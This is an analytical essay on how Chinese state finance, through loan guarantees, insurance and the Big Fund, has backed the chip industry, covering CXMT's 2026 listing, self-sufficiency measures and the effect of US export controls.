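A guarantee lets a bank tolerate far more failed loans than cheap refinancing does. Under the 2024 terms, the relending facility saved a bank 0.45 percentage points. If the bank again recovers 40 percent from a failed borrower, that saving alone covers an extra failure rate of 0.75 percent a year. With a full 80 percent guarantee, the bank's loss on a failed loan drops from 60 to 12 per 100 lent, and the same saving covers an extra failure rate of 3.75 percent. (This assumes that the loan qualifies for both schemes, and it ignores the guarantee fee.) Quite a few young companies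 have extra failure rates between those two figures.

In 2025 the programme helped about 34,400 companies borrow more than RMB 140 billion, an average of about RMB 4 million each. It can guarantee up to RMB 30 million for one company. That could be useful to a small chip designer, but the memory maker Changxin Xinqiao raised 1,300 times as much from its shareholders in 2023.

Insurance covers mishaps that can happen long before a company defaults, such as a failed production trial or a fault in the first machine of a new type. In March 2026 regulators called for dedicated insurance products for integrated circuits. For chips, cover for first machines may be the most valuable kind. A factory that tries an unproven Chinese tool risks ruining expensive wafers, and insurance would make it less costly to be the toolmaker's first customer. Regulators reported more than RMB 2 trillion of technology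 insurance in 2025, but this is the total amount insured, not the amount insurers have paid out.

### Has the money moved?

Liu's essay has yet to draw a widely noticed reply, and there is little evidence so far that the reforms have changed who gets funded. Banks still hold around 90 percent of the financial system's assets, according to OMFIF's *Can China build a financial powerhouse by 2030?* (2026). Direct financing, mainly shares and bonds, makes up about 31 percent of China's broadest measure of funding for the economy. These proportions change slowly, so they don't show that the reforms have failed, but China's financial system clearly still relies mainly on banks.

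The count of 34,400 guaranteed borrowers is more encouraging, although some of them would surely have found a loan anyway. The government scores companies on "innovation points" to decide which to put forward for relending. Researchers could get better evidence by comparing companies that scored just high enough with those that narrowly missed, to see whether the first group borrowed more. Until someone does, it is safer to say that Beijing has built the system Liu describes than that the system has redirected much money.

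### Where the Big Fund fits

The Big Fund exercises control in the older way, by owning shares. Its second phase held 8.73 percent of the memory maker CXMT before the company listed, according to TrendForce's *China's Big Fund Phase III Pivot* (2026). The first phase holds 11.97 percent of Yangtze Memory (YMTC), and the second holds 11.38 percent.

Other public bodies own much of the rest. 巨嘴鸟大王 (2026), in *长江存储冲刺IPO*, calculates from company registration data that sixteen state shareholders hold about 96.6 percent of YMTC. CXMT's ownership is more mixed, with no controlling shareholder and investors that include Alibaba and the phone maker Xiaomi. But China Securities Journal's *长鑫科技将上市，串起60家机构和30余家A股公司* (2026) traces CXMT's two largest holdings to vehicles backed by the city of Hefei, and Anhui province's investment company is also among the top five shareholders. The city took the biggest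 early risk. In 2016 a Hefei state company supplied RMB 14.4 billion of the RMB 18 billion for CXMT's first phase, and the Big Fund's second phase invested later.

"Control without ownership" is therefore a poor description of China's memory industry, though it may still describe the companies that supply it. A plausible inference is that Beijing uses ownership where one factory needs tens of billions of yuan, far more than a guarantee could cover, and uses cheap loans, guarantees and insurance for the many smaller companies that make tools, materials and designs. The Big Fund's third phase falls between the two, since it has mostly bought minority stakes in such suppliers. It also fits the part of Liu's system in which state-owned funds anchor investments that others then join.

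### What a listing gives the state

CXMT listed in Shanghai on 27 July 2026. It sold 6.688 billion new shares, about 10 percent of the company, according to Global Times' *CXMT releases IPO prospectus as China accelerates tech sector listings* (2026). The shares sold for RMB 8.66 each and closed the first day at RMB 49, up 466 percent. Xinhua's *China's leading memory chipmaker CXMT surges 466 pct after blockbuster IPO* (2026) put the company's value at more than RMB 3.2 trillion, the highest of any company on the mainland exchanges.

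At that price the Big Fund's stake was worth roughly RMB 257 billion on paper, more than the RMB 204 billion that the second phase raised for all its investments.

Turning the paper value into cash will be much harder. CXMT sold new shares, so the proceeds of about RMB 58 billion (about RMB 66 billion with an option to sell extra shares) went to the company for new capacity and research, and the state investors received nothing. Chinese law also bars pre-listing shareholders from selling for a year after the listing. The first-day price came from trading in a small fraction of the company, and RMB 257 billion is nearly twice the record RMB 140 billion of CXMT shares traded that day. The fund could sell only slowly, and the price might fall a long way as it sold.

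CXMT also sold its shares cheaply. It raised RMB 58 billion from shares that were worth about RMB 328 billion at the end of their first day of trading. No company could count on getting the full first-day price, but selling at even half that price would have raised almost three times as much money for chipmaking.

The listing also doesn't show that the new rules for unprofitable companies work, because CXMT no longer needed them. It expected a profit of RMB 50 billion to 57 billion for the first half of 2026, as demand from AI data centres lifted the memory market. YMTC, whose application the exchange accepted in August 2026, earned RMB 13.3 billion in 2025 before one-off items, according to China Economic Weekly's *长存控股来了！金融机构股东图谱浮现* (2026). State shareholders had provided the patient capital years earlier. The Big Fund's first phase was a founding investor in YMTC in 2016 and has waited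 ten years for a chance to sell its shares on the stock market.

Some reinvestment has begun. Digital Today reported in June 2026 that the Big Fund had recovered at least RMB 10 billion that year by selling shares in SMIC and in a maker of silicon wafers. This money belongs to the fund's earlier phases and ultimately to their shareholders, who would have to decide to put it back into chips. It does not automatically go to the third phase, which is a separate company. The finance ministry and China Development Bank's investment arm could reinvest quite easily because they are large shareholders in both the first and third phases. CXMT has also become an investor, through a subsidiary that holds 30 percent of a new RMB 3.91 billion fund for chips and other advanced technology, alongside Alibaba, a chip equipment maker and a fund with Shanghai state backing.

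CXMT reserved a quarter of its initial offering, worth RMB 14.4 billion, for chosen investors. China Securities Journal lists social security and pension funds, national funds and insurers among them. These investors made a large profit on the first day. If the Big Fund later sells its own stake to similar institutions, much of the risk of China's memory industry will move to other public balance sheets, and some of it to people's pensions.

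## Has state money brought China closer to making its own chips?

China's progress toward making its own chips is usually measured by the self-sufficiency rate, the share of its chip demand that domestic production meets. Analysts disagree about which production counts as domestic. CXMT and YMTC are now very profitable, but profits are a poor measure of how far China can supply itself.

Factories in China, including foreign-owned ones, made 16 percent of the chips the country used in 2020, according to *Huawei is Quietly Dominating China's Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2024), a report from the research institutes IGCC and MERICS. A stricter measure leaves out foreign-owned factories, whose owners must obey foreign export rules and might stop supplying Chinese customers in a crisis. The Hoover Institution's *Silicon Triangle* put the output of companies headquartered in China at only about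 6.6 percent of the country's consumption in 2021, when the Chinese market was worth $192.5 billion.

Neither percentage shows whether China can make a particular kind of chip. A country that spends 80 percent of its chip budget on simple chips and the rest on advanced ones, and makes all of the simple chips but none of the advanced ones, has a self-sufficiency rate of 80 percent. Yet an embargo would leave its data centres without processors. Counting chips is even more misleading, because a part worth a few cents counts as much as an AI processor worth thousands of dollars. Sherri Wang (2026) reported in *China's chip output jumps nearly 350% in a decade* that China's larger factories made 484 billion chips in 2025, up from 109 billion in 2015. Nearly all of that growth, about 16 percent a year, could have come from cheap chips.

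### Targets and results

The Made in China 2025 plan aimed for 40 percent self-sufficiency in chips by 2020 and 70 percent by 2025. In 2019 Beijing raised the 2020 goal to 58 percent, but the rate in 2020 was 16 percent. Manners (2026) writes in *China plan for 80% semiconductor self-sufficiency* that China also "fell well short" of the 2025 goal. The latest widely quoted rate is 33 percent for 2024, less than half that goal. TrendForce takes this figure from the newspaper Nikkei and describes it as the share of domestic supply that Chinese companies provide.

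The 33 percent and Hoover's 6.6 percent almost certainly measure different things. The higher figure may, for example, include chips that Chinese companies design and foreign factories make. If both figures measured the same thing, Chinese companies would have quintupled their share in three years. But Caixin Global's *China's chip strategy for the AI era* (2025) reports that Chinese chip manufacturing revenue grew 144 percent between 2018 and 2024. Even if all of that growth had come after 2021, in a market that did not grow, 6.6 percent would have become only 16 percent.

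In March 2026, 13 industry executives, including the chairmen of YMTC and the equipment maker Naura, proposed a new goal of 80 percent by 2030. To get there from 33 percent in 2024, Chinese supply would have to outgrow demand by about 16 percent a year for six years. If demand grew 10 percent a year, supply would have to grow more than 27 percent a year.

The executives also want China to have built and tested a 7-nanometre production line with only Chinese equipment by 2030, and to have stable production at 14 nanometres. (Chipmakers label each generation of their technology in nanometres, and a smaller number means denser circuits.) These goals are more informative than the 80 percent target because they show what the industry's leaders think it cannot yet do.

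### What Chinese companies can make

China's strongest position is in mature chips, which are made with older processes and used in cars, appliances and industrial machines. Hsiao (2026), in *China's foundries have won the mature-node argument, not the self-sufficiency one*, found that China's contract chipmakers could fill their factories, raise prices and earn money on these chips in the first half of 2026, largely by selling to Chinese customers. Ma (2026), in *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*, reported for the state newspaper Global Times that SMIC's revenue reached a record $3.19 billion in the third quarter, with 90.8 percent of it coming from China. That revenue includes sales of some advanced chips as well as mature ones.

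The materials are also increasingly Chinese. Nikkei Asia's *China targets 70% advanced domestic silicon wafer use by 2026* (2026) describes an unspoken mandate for chipmakers to buy most of their 12-inch wafers from domestic suppliers. Its sources expected China to meet this target, unlike several others.

The memory maker CXMT runs three 12-inch factories and took in RMB 118.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Zhang (2026), in *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings*. That was seven times its revenue a year earlier. No memory maker increases its output sevenfold in a year, so much of the revenue growth must have come from higher prices during the worldwide shortage. CXMT's technology has also improved. According to an August DIGITIMES headline, its DDR5 memory, the current standard for computers, scored within 1 percent of a product from South Korea's SK Hynix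 on a benchmark. Neither result is strong evidence of how well CXMT can make high-bandwidth memory, the stacked kind that AI processors need.

Advanced processors are much scarcer. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) argues that SMIC's limited production at 7 nanometres is a more immediate obstacle to replacing Nvidia than chip design. According to fnnews (2026), the American investment bank Goldman Sachs estimated that China's supply of wafers at 7 nanometres and below fell 92 percent short of demand in 2025. The bank expects the shortfall to shrink to 34 percent by 2035, when factories would supply 410,000 wafers a month against demand for 619,000. It assumes that supply grows 46 percent a year and demand 17 percent.

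Those growth rates imply that Chinese factories supplied roughly 9,000 of the 129,000 advanced wafers a month that China wanted in 2025. The shortfall would grow from about 120,000 wafers a month to 209,000, even as it shrank as a percentage of demand, so the forecast is less encouraging than it looks. China would also have to sustain output growth of 46 percent a year for a decade.

Chinese companies' share of AI chip sales in China can rise without any rise in production. If they sell 50 chips and foreign companies sell another 50, the domestic share is 50 percent. If foreign sales then drop to 5, the domestic share rises to 91 percent, and buyers have 45 fewer chips. Forecasts of market share therefore don't show on their own that China is closer to making its own chips. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*, expected the two Chinese companies to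 dominate the country's AI servers, and Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* relays an even stronger forecast from analysts.

In 2025, 35 percent of the equipment used by China's chip industry was Chinese, up from 25 percent the year before, according to industry association data cited in *China's chip industry uses 35 percent domestically sourced equipment* (van Gerven, 2026). The share exceeded 40 percent for etching, which carves patterns into a wafer, and for thin-film deposition, which adds layers to it. Foreign companies still supplied most of the equipment, and Hsiao identifies remaining gaps in lithography and high-end metrology (the instruments that check a chip's tiny features).

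Lithography is the hardest of these to replace. Only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, whose very short wavelength produces the finest patterns. A factory can reach 7 nanometres with older machines by exposing the same layer several times, as Taiwan's TSMC did at first. Each extra exposure takes machine time and adds a chance of error, so the factory produces fewer good chips for the same investment. The executives' 2030 plan includes a Chinese equivalent of ASML, but Chinascope, summarising Nikkei's report, still describes a substantial gap.

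Chinese chip designers also depend on foreign suppliers, and Washington can cut off their access to design software. In 2025 it restricted exports of the software that engineers use to lay out circuits, then lifted the restriction within a month, according to the Taipei Times.

### What money cannot buy

The 2019 Huawei listing applied to one group of companies. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department went much further and restricted exports to China of advanced chips, the equipment for making them and related know-how. It tightened those rules a year later, according to CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger*. The Netherlands and Japan introduced licensing rules for some chipmaking equipment in 2023. China already could not buy extreme ultraviolet machines, because ASML has refrained from selling them there since 2019, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *China’s Defiant Chip Strategy*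 (2024).

The United States has since loosened its chip export controls and then tightened them. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China its H200, a powerful AI processor though not its best, in return for a quarter of the revenue. Since 19 November 2026, a Commerce Department rule has required exporters to get a licence before supplying advanced chips to data centres that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exemption for many American-owned buyers. BIS (2026), the bureau that enforces the controls, said it wanted to stop Chinese companies from getting around them by renting computers in third countries.

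American regulators presume that an advanced processor falls under the controls if its designer lacks US approval, and the new rule leaves factories abroad fewer ways to prove otherwise. Chinese designers will therefore find it harder to have their chips made overseas. Many will presumably turn to SMIC, which already has too little advanced capacity to meet demand.

The state can pay for buildings, engineers, years of losses and any machine that a supplier is free to sell. This covers most of what a mature chip factory needs, and China has done best in mature chips. The state cannot buy an extreme ultraviolet machine at any price. It can pay Chinese engineers to develop one, but a bigger budget does not guarantee that they will succeed, or that they will do so by a given date.

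### Liu on breakthroughs

Liu argues that Beijing concentrates on critical technologies and does not try to make everything at home. This suggests judging its progress more by whether it can replace technologies that other countries can withhold than by an overall percentage. By that standard, the all-Chinese 7-nanometre line is the test to use rather than the 80 percent goal, though she does not discuss either.

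Her 2026 essay makes a more limited claim for the new financial system. Technology companies that raise money from Chinese investors and list on Chinese exchanges have less to fear if Washington forces American investors to sell or threatens to remove Chinese companies from American exchanges. Liu concedes that domestic finance cannot fully replace the expertise and prestige that come with global capital. The system is meant to ensure that a shortage of capital does not stop China from pursuing genuine breakthroughs, but she writes that it "remains uncertain" whether it will make China better at achieving them.

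There is little further evidence on chips. Liu had already hinted at the limits of money in *China's Long Economic War* (2025), an essay for Foreign Affairs. She wrote that Beijing's short-term priority was to win concessions on the advanced technology it needed to speed up chip development, which suggests that it lacked more than capital.

Liu wrote most directly about chips when Trump approved the H200 sales, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Consequences of Exporting Nvidia’s H200 Chips to China*. She wrote that China "buys today to learn today, with the intention to build tomorrow", and argued that by imposing controls and then relaxing them, Washington had pushed China towards self-reliance and taught it that the United States would back down.

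The first half of this is more convincing than the second. Owning an H200 helps a company train AI models, but it does little for a factory that lacks the machines to make such a chip. Every H200 that a Chinese company buys may also mean a lost order for Huawei. *China chip substitution accelerates as chill effect looms* (Jay Liu, 2026) cites market sources who say Beijing has pressed AI companies to use more local chips, so Beijing seems to share that worry. Zongyuan Zoe Liu's argument is also hard to test, because she counts both tightening and loosening as help for China. She could reply that the damage comes from switching between them.

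### Is the gap closing?

Optimists emphasise how much Chinese customers now buy from domestic chipmakers. Harwit (2025), in *PRC Industrial Policy in the U.S.-China Semiconductor Chip Competition*, credits industrial policy and state investment with China's dominance in mature chips, and sees Huawei quickly developing competitive AI chips. The industry observers Ma cites go further, calling the shift to domestic chips irreversible whatever the US government does. They expect much greater breakthroughs within three years.

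Chris McGuire, Liu's colleague at the Council on Foreign Relations, gave a far bleaker assessment of China's AI chips in December 2025. By his account, Nvidia's H200 was better than any chip Huawei planned to make for at least the next two years, and Huawei's roadmap showed its 2026 chips performing worse than its best existing ones. Huawei could make only a small fraction of the computing power that Nvidia produced each year, and McGuire thought the gap was widening.

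These claims conflict less than they seem to, because Chinese buyers can switch permanently to domestic chips even while those chips remain scarce and inferior. The optimists have the stronger case on mature chips, and McGuire has the stronger case on advanced ones, where a 92 percent shortfall is hard to explain away. They disagree mainly about how fast China can expand advanced production without the best machines.

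The Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, estimates how much the American lead in AI computing power depends on Chinese chip production. If Washington strictly enforces its export controls and withdraws the H200 licences, the United States would have 12 times as much AI computing power in 2027 as Chinese companies could use. By 2030 the ratio would be 17 if Chinese chip production grew weakly, but only 5 if it grew fast. With looser controls, the 2030 ratio would be 5 with weak growth and 3 with fast growth, so domestic production matters much more to China when it cannot buy or rent American chips.

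### State funds or American pressure?

State funds were only one cause of the progress. American export controls cut Chinese buyers off from foreign suppliers, and Beijing pressed factories and AI companies to buy from domestic suppliers. Both would have brought Chinese chipmakers customers even without the Big Fund.

According to OKDIARIO's *Washington tried to slow China’s chips*, Xu Zhijun, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, has thanked the United States "for enabling our country's semiconductor industry chain to truly grow". He has an interest in persuading Washington that its controls backfired. But CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* also argues that the controls prompted a national effort to replace Western technology, citing Huawei's recovery after 2019. Wessner (2026), in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*,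 concludes that controls can delay China but cannot secure a lasting American lead.

Beijing's push to make its own chips began before the U.S. export controls. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* notes that Chinese policy already sought self-reliance, and the Big Fund was created five years before the United States put Huawei on its Entity List. But the controls may well explain why customers became willing to buy Chinese chips. A phone maker that could buy a proven American chip had little reason to risk a Chinese one until it feared losing its American supplier.

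The early results of state funding were disappointing. After six years of the Big Fund, and before the broad controls of 2022, China had reached 16 percent against an original target of 40. But chip factories take years to build and fill, so some of the money spent before 2020 would have paid off only later.

Caixin Global reports that revenue rose 156 percent in chip design and 144 percent in manufacturing between 2018 and 2024. The Big Fund's first phase invested mainly in manufacturers, but manufacturing did not grow faster than design, as it should have if the fund's money had been the main cause of growth. Demand from customers looking for Chinese replacements would have helped both. The comparison is crude, because local governments and private investors also put money into the industry.

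The result is clearer for equipment, where the Chinese share rose by ten points in 2025. The Big Fund's third phase, which concentrates on toolmakers, can hardly have caused the rise, because its first publicly disclosed deal came only that September and was small. A better explanation is the reported requirement that chipmakers buy at least half of their new equipment from domestic suppliers before they can expand, although van Gerven also credits financial support. Earlier public money may have helped the toolmakers become good enough to make such a rule practical. The export controls probably influenced where the state invested, since Beijing concentrated on design and factories before the Huawei listing and put much more effort into the rest of the supply chain afterwards.

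Memory chips are the best case for state money. Hefei paid for most of CXMT's first phase in 2016, two years before Washington cut off ZTE's American supplies and three years before the Huawei listing. Few private investors would have accepted years of losses to challenge the Korean and American leaders. When the shortage came, CXMT already had the factories to profit from it. But memory prices swing widely, and if there had been a glut instead, the same factories might now be losing money.
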